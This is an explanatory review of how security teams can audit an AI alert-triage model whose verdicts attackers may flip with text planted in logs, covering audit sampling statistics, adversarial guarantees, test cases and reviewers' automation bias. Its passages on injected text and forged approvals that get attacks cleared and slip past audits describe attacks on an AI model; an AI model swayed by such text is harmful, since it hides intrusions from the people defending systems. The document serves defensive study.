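*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent all 400, so there are probably about 50 cancers in that group. Scaling up the abnormal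 group in the same way gives about 67 cancers. The corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

Begg and Greenes proposed this correction. It assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the choice of whom to biopsy did not depend on who was ill. A security team would violate that assumption if its analysts rechecked only the cleared alerts that looked odd.

The correction is also unstable when few misses turn up. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected rate would have been 87%, and if they had found none it would have been 100%.

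*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that investigating flagged alerts more thoroughly can't replace checking the cleared ones. The flagged alerts would be the same whether none of the cleared alerts were attacks or all of them were, so an auditor who sees only the flagged alerts must reach the same conclusion in both cases. The only upper limit on missed attacks that holds in both cases is the total number of cleared alerts.

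### What a random audit can find

The team therefore needs an audit sample. It draws cleared cases at random, each with a known probability of selection, and checks their verdicts independently. Suppose the team audits 100 cleared alerts a day.

With tampering, 20 of the 9,020 cleared alerts are attacks, so the chance that a day's audit finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 20/9,020)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.20.

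Raising the chance to 95% takes about 1,350 audits, or nearly two weeks of work. Even then, the team can't tell whether anything unusual has happened, because ordinary mistakes also produce false clearances. The table shows what 1,350 audits might find.

| False clearances found | Estimated number per day | Chance without tampering | Chance with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 7 | 33% | 15% |
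| 2 | 13 | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 20 | 13% | 22% |
| 4 | 27 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 or more | 33 or more | 2% | 18% |

The team is about as likely to find two false clearances in an ordinary fortnight as in one with tampering. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 21,000 audits from before the tampering and another 21,000 from while it continues. At 100 audits a day, each set would take seven months.

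An audit can find no false clearances even when there are many. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* random audits find none, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100 clean audits, that limit is 3% of the cleared alerts, or about 270, which is more than the number of attacks the model receives in a day.

The rate can also be low when the problem is serious. With tampering, only 0.2% of cleared alerts are attacks, but those 20 alerts are a fifth of all the attacks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of items matter, and an audit shows that the ones the filter missed are no more than 0.5% of all items, the filter may still have missed half of the ones that matter.

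### Auditing where tampering is likely

The team needs far fewer audits if it can narrow the search. Suppose a text detector marks 300 of the cleared alerts as suspicious, and all ten tampered cases are among them. One in 30 of these alerts is then a false clearance, so about 90 audits, which the team can do in a day, give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Auditing only those 300 would be risky, because injected text that reads like an ordinary remark may never set off the detector. But if the team audits suspicious alerts more heavily than others, it can't treat the audited cases as typical of the pile. For example, if it audits each of the 300 with probability 0.3 and each of the other 8,720 with probability 0.01, it will audit about 177 cases a day and typically find three false clearances. Applying that rate to the whole pile would give an estimate of about 150 false clearances when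 there are only 20.

The remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each false clearance as 1/*π* cases, where *π* was its chance of being audited:

*estimated false clearances* = sum of 1/*π* over the false clearances found.

Each false clearance the audit finds among the suspicious alerts counts as 3.3 cases, because the audit misses an average of 2.3 others like it. Among the other alerts, the audit misses an average of 99 for each one it finds, so each counts as 100.

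The weighted estimate is exactly right on average, but it can be far off on a single day. If the ten ordinary mistakes are all among the 8,720 other alerts, the audit finds none of them on about nine days in ten, and the estimate is then about 10. On most of the remaining days it finds one, and the estimate is about 110. Weighting corrects the bias from auditing suspicious alerts more heavily, but it can't make up for how few of the other alerts the team checks.

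Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Popular content with a high risk score is more likely to be sampled, and a small constant added to each score ensures that content with a very low score can still be sampled. Because of the weighting, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

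The same holds if an attacker manipulates the score. If the team samples mainly by confidence, text that makes a model more confident in a false clearance will keep the case out of most audits. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled, but it gets noisier and the case gets harder to catch. Pinterest has a language model label the sampled content, but a triage team should have people label it, since a model would read the planted text again.

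### Correcting for known error rates

Auditing is expensive, so a team may prefer to measure the model's error rates once and then use them to correct the daily totals. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. Let *f* be the share of alerts the model flags, *s* its sensitivity (the share of attacks it flags) and *t* its specificity (the share of harmless alerts it clears). The estimated share of alerts that are attacks is

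(*f* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

On the ordinary day, *f* is 0.099, *s* is 0.90 and *t* is 9,000/9,900, or about 0.909. The formula gives 0.01, which matches the actual 100 attacks in 10,000 cases.

On the day with tampering, the model flags ten fewer alerts. If the team still uses the old sensitivity of 0.90, the formula gives about 88 attacks instead of the true 100, so a drop in detection looks like a drop in attacks. Since the analysts confirmed 80, the team would conclude that the model missed about eight, slightly fewer than usual, when it actually missed 20.

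Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error in general. If *ρ* is the true share of attacks, *s*<sub>0</sub> and *t*<sub>0</sub> are the rates measured earlier and *s*\* and *t*\* are the rates that now apply, the estimate is off by

[*ρ*(*s*\* − *s*<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − *ρ*)(*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*\*)] / (*s*<sub>0</sub> + *t*<sub>0</sub> − 1).

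In the example this comes to −0.0012, which corresponds to the 12 missing attacks. Such errors also have causes other than tampering. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three AI judges assessing web-browsing agents recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of tasks but only 18% to 48% on the longest third.

Even with the right error rates, the correction is imprecise when what is being counted is rare. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of the uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV. In the triage example, a change of 30 in the number of flagged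 alerts, which is ordinary from day to day, moves the estimate by about 37 attacks, three times as much as the tampering does.

A team can avoid outdated error rates by measuring them again on a current random sample, as Dobi and colleagues recommend. The sample can then include tampered cases. But the team must again audit cleared alerts, with the sample sizes that requires.

### Looking at the results every day

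A team that audits every day will want to check the results daily and raise the alarm as soon as they look bad. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when used this way. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at a single look planned in advance, and every further look is another chance to miss it. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of cases and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the streams. A confidence sequence, an interval designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%, though it was wider on average.

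These methods work like a series of fair bets. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the false clearance rate is still at its usual level of 10 in 9,010. Each false clearance that an audit finds doubles the stake, and each correct clearance shrinks it by about 0.11%. If the claim is true, gains and losses balance on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the stake as often as it likes and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

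About 625 correct clearances in a row would halve the stake. Without tampering, the audit finds a false clearance about once in 900 cases, so the stake tends to shrink. With tampering, it finds one about once in 450, so the stake tends to grow, reaching 20 after roughly 7,000 to 8,000 audits on average, or about two and a half months at 100 a day. Comparing two periods would take much longer, with 21,000 audits in each, mainly because the bet treats the usual rate as known. If the team has set that rate too low, ordinary mistakes will eventually raise the alarm.

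### Guarantees against an adversary

Several papers from autumn 2026 offer guarantees for audits of AI judgments. Most of them address ordinary model errors, and a guarantee can fail if an attacker chooses the cases.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, allow for an adversary explicitly. Their basic method audits every verdict whose confidence is below a threshold and spot-checks the others with a small probability *γ*. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so the team audits more. When an audit below the threshold finds one, the threshold falls slightly. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape auditing close to a target *α*. The expected share differs from the target by at most

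(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / *n*,

where *η* sets how far the threshold moves each time and *n* is the expected number of errors so far. The result holds even if the cases change in response to earlier audits. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) had already controlled wrong acceptances without assumptions about the cases, but Gibbs and colleagues find that its method tends to audit more than necessary.

The slow growth of *n* is a problem for triage. With 20 false clearances a day and spot checks on one verdict in 100, the 1/*γ* term alone allows the escaping share to miss its target by 50 percentage points after ten days, and by five points after 100 days. Gibbs and colleagues also have a version for rare errors, which limits unaudited errors as a share of all verdicts. In the example, that share is 0.2% with tampering and no audits, so the team would meet a 1% target without doing anything.

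Their safety experiments used two collections of cases, the first with 30% errors and the second with 21%. The second included requests disguised to defeat automated judges, and two of their three methods missed slightly more errors in it than the target allowed.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) audits a fixed set of records and gives a confidence sequence that is valid whatever the true labels are. One of its datasets has 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners can earn money for biodiversity. Experts' corrections to the submitted labels reduced the diversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. The paper's method estimated the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points after a median of 603 audits, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method. A two-point margin is useful when about 13% of labels are wrong, but it is nine times the false clearance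 rate in the triage example.

Other methods assume that the cases follow a regular pattern. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses AI judgments to decide which cases people should label, and assumes that the cases are independent draws from an unchanging source. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, that the team knows how often the AI gives each answer to each kind of case. If harmful cases almost never get a verdict of "harmless, 99% confident", such a method treats that verdict as strong evidence that a case is harmless, but tampering can cause harmful cases to get it.

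| Study | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the cases | If an adversary picks the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari | An upper limit on missed cases in a fixed pile | Nothing | Holds |
| Gibbs and colleagues | The share of errors that escape auditing stays near a target | Nothing | Holds, but weak when errors are rare |
| Lin and colleagues | An interval for the error rate in a fixed dataset, valid at every look | Nothing | Holds |
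| Ameur and colleagues | An interval for an AI's success rate, valid at every look | The success rate stays the same | Fails if the adversary changes the rate |
| Gao and colleagues | An interval for the average human label, valid at every look | Independent cases from a fixed source | Fails if the adversary changes the mix |
| *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* | A test that combines AI and human judgments | The AI's error rates are known | Fails |

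The guarantees that hold rely on the team randomly drawing the cases it audits. An attacker may choose which cases to tamper with, the wording and the timing, but not which cases the team audits. The draw therefore has to be unpredictable, and an insider who could see it in advance would defeat it.

These methods also assume that auditors are always right, but when attacks are rare, even a small error rate distorts the estimate. If auditors mistake 0.2% of harmless cleared alerts for attacks, the daily estimate rises by 18, when only 20 cleared alerts are really attacks. If they miss half of those 20, perhaps because they read the model's explanation first, the estimate falls by ten.

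### Planted test cases

A team can put known attacks into the stream and count how many the model clears, instead of searching for rare ones. Airports do this with luggage screeners. In *Threat Image Projection*, the US Transportation Security Administration describes software that projects images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of real bags to test officers during their daily work.

Test cases take little work to check because the team already knows the answers, and it can make as many as it likes. To notice a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80%, with the same error risks as before, the team needs about 200 test attacks in each period instead of 21,000 audits.

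But the two methods measure different things. When a model judges each alert separately, text planted in one alert doesn't affect its verdict on another. The model would therefore still catch 90% of test attacks that contain no planted text, even while it cleared an attacker's own cases. Such tests can show that a vendor's update has made the model worse, but not that somebody is tampering with real alerts.

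Test attacks that contain planted text measure whether the model resists such text, especially if each is paired with an otherwise identical copy without it. The result covers only the kinds of text the team thought to include. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attach the same condition to their stress tests, which vary the wording of known items by a procedure fixed in advance. If a model catches all of 300 randomly drawn test attacks, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of attacks made in that way. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker with a new cover story, who may succeed far more often.

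Test cases also need to resemble real ones. The test images used at airports vary a lot in difficulty and don't always look realistic, so it isn't clear how well an officer's score reflects performance on real bags. Similarly, a model might catch an artificial log entry because of an oddity that real attacks lack.

A team can also use test cases to check the assumption that its auditors are always right. If it slips 20 known attacks into the audit sample and the auditors recognise 15, they probably miss about a quarter of the real false clearances too. The team can then raise its estimate by a third, though this adjustment is rough with only 20 tests.

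### A single targeted attack

All of these methods depend on there being many false clearances, but an attacker may need only one. Suppose planted text gets one extra attack cleared on an otherwise ordinary day. The number of cleared cases rises from 9,010 to 9,011, and a random audit of 100 of them has a 1.1% chance of including that attack.

To have a 95% chance of including it, the team would have to audit 95% of the pile, or about 8,560 alerts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on how much any audit must check to show that a pile contains no missed cases, whatever procedure it uses. If the audit wrongly passes a bad pile at most 5% of the time and passes a clean one at least 95% of the time, it has to check at least 90% of a clean pile on average.

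An attacker who keeps using the method is more likely to be caught. If one case a day were tampered with, 100 random audits a day would have a 98% chance of finding at least one such case within a year. But the team might not recognise it as tampering, because the same audits would also find about 40 ordinary false clearances in that time. To tell them apart, the team would need to run a paired test on each false clearance that contained suspicious text.

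If missing even one case of a certain kind would be intolerable, the team has to check every case of that kind instead of a sample. For example, it might have a person review every alert from the servers that handle payments, whatever the model's verdict. That is feasible for 50 alerts a day but not for 9,000, so the team has to decide in advance which systems an attacker would most want to reach.

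## How reviewers' trust in the model adds to the error

Asking a person to read every alert from the payment servers helps only if that person catches the model's mistakes. Many organisations rely on this safeguard for all their cases. The argument for it is that an advisory model can't act, so a false verdict does no harm until a person accepts it, and a competent person won't accept a verdict the evidence contradicts.

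The argument depends on four premises:

- The reviewer sees the case.
- The reviewer looks at the evidence, not just the model's account of it.
- The reviewer judges independently of the model.
- The reviewer has time to disagree.

If software closes cleared cases automatically, nobody sees them. If it doesn't, the main danger is automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated aid when other evidence contradicts it.

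### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most relevant evidence is a randomised trial by Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each email came with a folder of evidence, including screenshots, the raw text and the links. One group of 52 analysts worked without AI, and another 56 saw the agent's verdict and explanation. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with the flagged ones first, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

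The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes for it. To make a false clearance, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that would suit a harmless email of the same kind. Each analyst's queue contained one false clearance and one false alarm. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email. Analysts without the agent judged the same kinds of email but saw no verdicts.

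| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong with the agent | Wrong without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, cleared (false clearance) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, flagged (false alarm) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, cleared | 14% | 35% |

Only the differences for cleared emails are too large to be explained by chance. Each analyst saw just one false clearance, so the gap of 29 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, but even a gap of about 12 points would be a serious loss.

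The analysts investigated when the agent labeled an email "malicious", but they trusted it and were less careful when the label was "not malicious", which is the verdict an attacker wants. Those with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than those without it, and they were not significantly more likely to accept a false alarm.

The clean verdicts seem to have made analysts slower to raise an alarm without making them much worse at telling the emails apart. A standard measure of that second ability is

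*discrimination* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For cleared emails it comes to about 1.2 with the agent (54% of the malicious emails caught, 14% of the harmless ones wrongly flagged) and 1.3 without it (83% and 35%). Shahriar and colleagues found something similar when reassuring cues made most models less ready to flag code.

Relaxing also made sense in the trial. Bono had told the analysts that the agent's clean verdicts were right 95% of the time, and in each queue 19 out of 20 were. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so accepting every clean verdict would have earned 19 points. Based on the error rates in the table, analysts would score about 18.5 points on the same 20 emails with the agent and 15.7 without it. Working without the agent's verdicts would have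 scored higher only if catching a malicious email had been worth about 14 points or more.

But the 95% is an average over emails that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who gets the agent to clear a particular email benefits from the trust that reviewers formed because of the agent's accuracy on other emails.

### Cleared cases that nobody sees

In the product itself, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, so no analyst would have seen the false clearance. Bono estimated the effect of this by combining the analysts' judgments of the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. With a faultless agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those working without it. They found 3.1 times as many when the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, one in five of its alarms was false, and a fifth of all the emails were malicious. In both cases, about 83%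 of the gain came from skipping the cleared emails.

Bono concludes that people need not review the emails the agent clears, because reviewers mostly agree with the agent and reviewing takes a lot of time. The numbers support this for ordinary mistakes. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent catches 80% of the malicious ones, while one in five of its flags is a false alarm. It flags 120 emails, 96 of them malicious, and clears 880, including the 24 malicious ones it missed.

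Analysts using the agent spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but that is too short to examine a folder of evidence.) At those speeds, analysts would need between five and six hours to read the flagged emails and would find 84 malicious ones, or one every four minutes. They would need about 26 hours to read the cleared emails and would find 13, or one every two hours, so many teams would reasonably use that time for other work.

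The same trial supports the opposite conclusion if someone is tampering with the verdicts. Analysts shown a false clearance still caught the error 54% of the time, but they can't catch errors in emails they never see. The average of two hours per email is also the wrong measure when an attacker decides which emails are cleared, because the 13 emails may include the one the attacker disguised.

Closing cleared cases automatically also makes an attack easier, because the planted text only has to sway the model. If a person read every case, the model's verdict would then have to sway that person too. The organisation can still truthfully say that analysts check the agent's work, but they don't see the cleared cases, which include any that an attacker has successfully tampered with.

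### How the errors combine

Bono's error rates can be combined with the chance that planted text works. Let *f* be the chance that the text turns a correct "malicious" verdict into "not malicious". If analysts review every email and see the verdict, the share of malicious emails they miss is

0.46*f* + 0.12(1 − *f*).

If cleared emails close unseen, every flipped verdict is a miss, so the share is

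*f* + 0.12(1 − *f*).

Analysts without the agent miss 17% whatever *f* is, since there is no verdict to flip.

| Chance that the text flips the verdict | Missed if analysts review every email | Missed if cleared emails close unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 12% |
| 5% | 14% | 16% |
| 15% | 17% | 25% |
| 20% | 19% | 30% |
| 35% | 24% | 43% |

The agent does more harm than good once *f* passes about 15% with full review, or about 6% with automatic closing. The last row uses the 35% that Talos reported for the best techniques found in real malware.

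This illustration combines separate studies and is not a forecast. The 35% comes from tests on malware, and the other figures come from phishing emails. The crossing points are also uncertain, because the agent's benefit on correctly flagged emails (12% missed instead of 17% or 18%) could be due to chance. If the agent doesn't help there, any flipped verdicts leave the analysts worse off than working alone. The formula also treats the model's mistakes and the analysts' as unrelated. If planted text mostly flips verdicts on borderline emails, which people probably find harder too, the true miss rate would be higher.

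The agent's ordinary mistakes also count towards *f*. Bono reports that the agent caught close to 80% of malicious emails in Microsoft's internal tests, so *f* may be about 20% even without tampering. For that case, with automatic closing, Bono estimates that analysts find 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts working alone. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduces the gap to four points, which could be due to chance.

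The comparison with analysts working alone assumes that somebody would otherwise read every email. Bono points out that some organisations may have found this work too unproductive to staff. A team that used to ignore most reports will catch more phishing with the agent, even if some attackers can get their emails cleared.

### Looking at the evidence

A reviewer who opens a cleared case may still not examine it closely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes an eye-tracking study of ten people who read breast scans for Britain's National Health Service. They read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The median reader's detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The AI had only failed to mark these cancers, and the readers apparently took the missing marks as reassurance. The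 study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but a cleared alert gives an analyst the same kind of reassurance.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, above invented facts and data leaks. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager said that people see the model work well in daily life and then at work, so they skip one review because it's easier, and then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having noticed the change.

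These are opinions, and the researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list. But the account is plausible because a reviewer who skips a check rarely faces consequences. If 95% of clean verdicts are right, someone who stops reading cleared cases will usually miss nothing, and may never hear about the cases where the verdict was wrong.

Scattered evidence also makes checking harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to a system as its output became harder to verify. This is a particular problem with a false approval in a log, because the reviewer may have to ask a colleague to refute it, while the summary that repeats it is already on the screen.

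### Judging independently

A model's verdict can influence how a reviewer reads the evidence, even when the reviewer looks carefully. The best-known demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience.

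| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap is between ratings made with correct suggestions and those made with wrong ones, so some of it may be due to the correct suggestions helping. An AI that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases would also be much worse than the systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

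Language models have a similar effect on doctors who know the models' weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

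Doctors who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covered the whole chain of reasoning. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for evidence against each diagnosis as well as for it. The group that received flawed recommendations also got the first-choice diagnosis right less often, 76.1% of the time instead of 90.5%. These averages seem to include the three cases in which that group received sound advice. If so, the flawed advice did more harm in the cases where it appeared than the averages show.

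The course didn't prevent the error, but the trial doesn't reveal whether it reduced it, because every participant had taken it.

Reviewers' tendency to trust the model may have little to do with its being a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI or a human expert. Brown and colleagues' AI judges also deferred to an expert's note. If an attacker's text imitates an expert, the model may defer to it, and the analyst may then defer to the model.

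### Time to disagree

Security teams adopt triage models because they are short of time, so the people checking the verdicts are usually in a hurry. Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who named time pressure, heavy workloads and fatigue among the causes of over-reliance.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate, and had limited time for half of the images. When they abandoned a correct estimate under time pressure, they moved further towards the AI's figure and so made larger errors, but they didn't abandon correct estimates more often.

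Time alone doesn't solve the problem, since the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases. A busy analyst who suspects a mistake also has to gather evidence and justify reopening the case, while accepting the verdict takes no further work.

### Evidence that people resist

Some studies find weaker deference. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time, though the AI made the experts more accurate overall. An earlier review of other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates are compatible with Bono's 46%, which includes analysts who would have missed the email anyway. The rates also depend on how often the aid is wrong. In Bono's trial, only one email in 25 was a false clearance, so the extra misses were about 1% of all the emails judged.

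People sometimes trust a model too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, led by Orson Xu, in which participants judged skin conditions with an AI's help. When the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, primary care doctors stayed about as accurate, but laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%.

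In a large trial at two Chinese hospitals, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested directly whether specialists copied from a chatbot's reports. The chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. The specialists spent 15 seconds on each report. The researchers did no better than chance at telling from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot. This is good evidence that the reports didn't distort the doctors' decisions in general. But nobody had planted errors in the reports, and they clearly disagreed with the doctor's notes in only 3% to 6% of cases, so there were few chances to see how doctors would handle a bad report. The doctors also examined the patients after reading the reports, whereas a security analyst often has only the log that the model has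 already read.

The evidence closest to everyday triage comes from a university's security team. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI companion that investigates alerts and drafts reports, then compared its drafts with the reports six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts used the draft's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. They often had context that the model lacked. For example, 15 of the alerts it labelled uncertain involved a tool for making a computer reachable from the internet, which is unusual in many companies but ordinary among students.

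The analysts did use independent judgment, but their changes to the companion's verdicts were nearly all toward benign. They closed 26 of the 40 uncertain cases as benign and raised only two to malicious. They reversed the companion's verdict on seven tickets, all from malicious to benign. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts.

Nobody checked those 38 verdicts independently, so they may all have been right. The analysts had also chosen which tickets to give the companion, and they were among the team's more experienced members. But a team that overrules a third of its model's verdicts could look well protected against tampering without ever having overruled a "harmless" verdict. The share of "harmless" verdicts that analysts reverse would be a better sign of protection.

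### Planted errors and injected text

In their experiments, Bono, Dratsch and colleagues, and the Pakistani team wrote the wrong advice themselves and did not alter the cases. No published experiment seems to have measured whether human reviewers catch a model's mistake when injected text caused it. Thurner and colleagues suggest a related test, which would compare senior and junior analysts working under time pressure with and without a model's help.

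The difference could make the error larger or smaller. A person who opens a tampered case may see the planted text, and an instruction for an AI to call the file clean would make most analysts more suspicious. The reviewer who found hidden instructions in a NeurIPS paper at first rejected it because of them. If people can't see the text, as in many tampered manuscripts and CVs, the reviewer at least reads the case without it.

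But a plausible false claim may persuade the person as well as the model. The model's explanation would also fit the case better than the ones in Bono's trial, which had to suit harmless emails of the same kind. A model that has accepted a forged approval can cite it, and an analyst who checks the log will find it there, so the explanation will match the evidence even though both come from the attacker.

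Errors were also far more common in these trials than they are likely to be in everyday work. The Pakistani doctors in the affected group received flawed advice in half their cases, which gave them more reason for suspicion than an analyst who sees one tampered verdict a year would have. But they had no warning of a specific attack, which a security team might have.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

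One remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgment before the software shows them the model's. Xu's study gives this some direct support. People, even doctors, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially if it came with an explanation. Their resistance to bad advice seems to depend partly on having thought about the case beforehand.

Deciding first doesn't stop people from changing their minds afterwards. Researchers measure how far someone moves with the weight of advice,

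(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research putting the usual average at about 0.3, and a study of family doctors estimating cancer risk with an AI that found 0.54.

Suppose an analyst thinks an email is 80% likely to be malicious and then learns that the model puts it at 10%. If the analyst gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.3, they end up at 59% and still flag the email. With a weight of 0.54, they end up at 42% and let it through. It may therefore be safer to make the reviewer's first judgment final, and send any case where the reviewer and the model disagree to a second person. The main drawback is that reviews take longer, because the reviewer has to work through each case without the model's help.

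### Showing where the text came from

A tool could also show reviewers the source of each claim that supports a verdict. Banstola and colleagues' analysts distrusted their companion's drafts until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it consulted. A separate program captured the screenshots, so the model couldn't forge them. The analysts then went from almost never using the companion to using it on nearly half of all tickets in the last four weeks. However, they may have just grown used to it, and other features changed too.

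The study didn't measure whether the screenshots helped analysts catch errors, but one incident suggests that asking about sources can help. The companion had made up a suspicious web address that looked just like a real finding, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

If an intruder has written a false approval into a log, a genuine screenshot of the log will show the approval and may make it look more official, so the reviewer also needs to know who could have written the text. Pandey and Bhujang's idea of making the model cite specific fields would be more useful if the software, not the model, marked each field that an outsider can fill in. This takes little work and seems worth doing, but no one has yet tested it on human reviewers.

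There is less evidence that showing reviewers the model's reasoning helps. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had seen a misleading answer did no better after seeing the reasoning behind it, though the estimates were extremely imprecise. Reasoning that starts from a planted claim may only make the false verdict more convincing.

### Blind second reads

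In a blind second read, someone judges a cleared case without knowing what the model decided. Bono's control group gives a rough idea of the benefit, because those analysts judged the same kinds of email without seeing verdicts. They missed 17% of the emails that carried a false clearance for the other group, instead of 46%. If a blind reader checked every cleared email and could reopen it, the share of malicious emails missed would be

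0.17*f* + 0.12(1 − *f*).

With *f* at 35%, this is about 14%, compared with 24% when reviewers see the verdict and 43% when cleared emails close unseen.

Blind review produces many false alarms. The unaided analysts wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious. In the example with 1,000 emails, blind readers would reopen about 300 of the 856 harmless emails that the agent had cleared, and reading all the cleared emails would take about 35 hours. Few teams could review every case this way, but they could do it for cases that contain suspicious text, for the systems an attacker would most want to reach, and for an audit sample, where a checker who sees the model's verdict would bias the estimate.

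The readers must also be unable to guess the verdict. If the software puts flagged cases at the top of the queue, anyone reading cases near the bottom knows that the model cleared them. Mixing cleared and flagged cases in random order prevents this.

Blind reading also keeps people in practice. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, they found such growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Other changes could explain the drop, but if relying on a model weakens unaided judgment, the 17% from Bono's trial would get worse over time.

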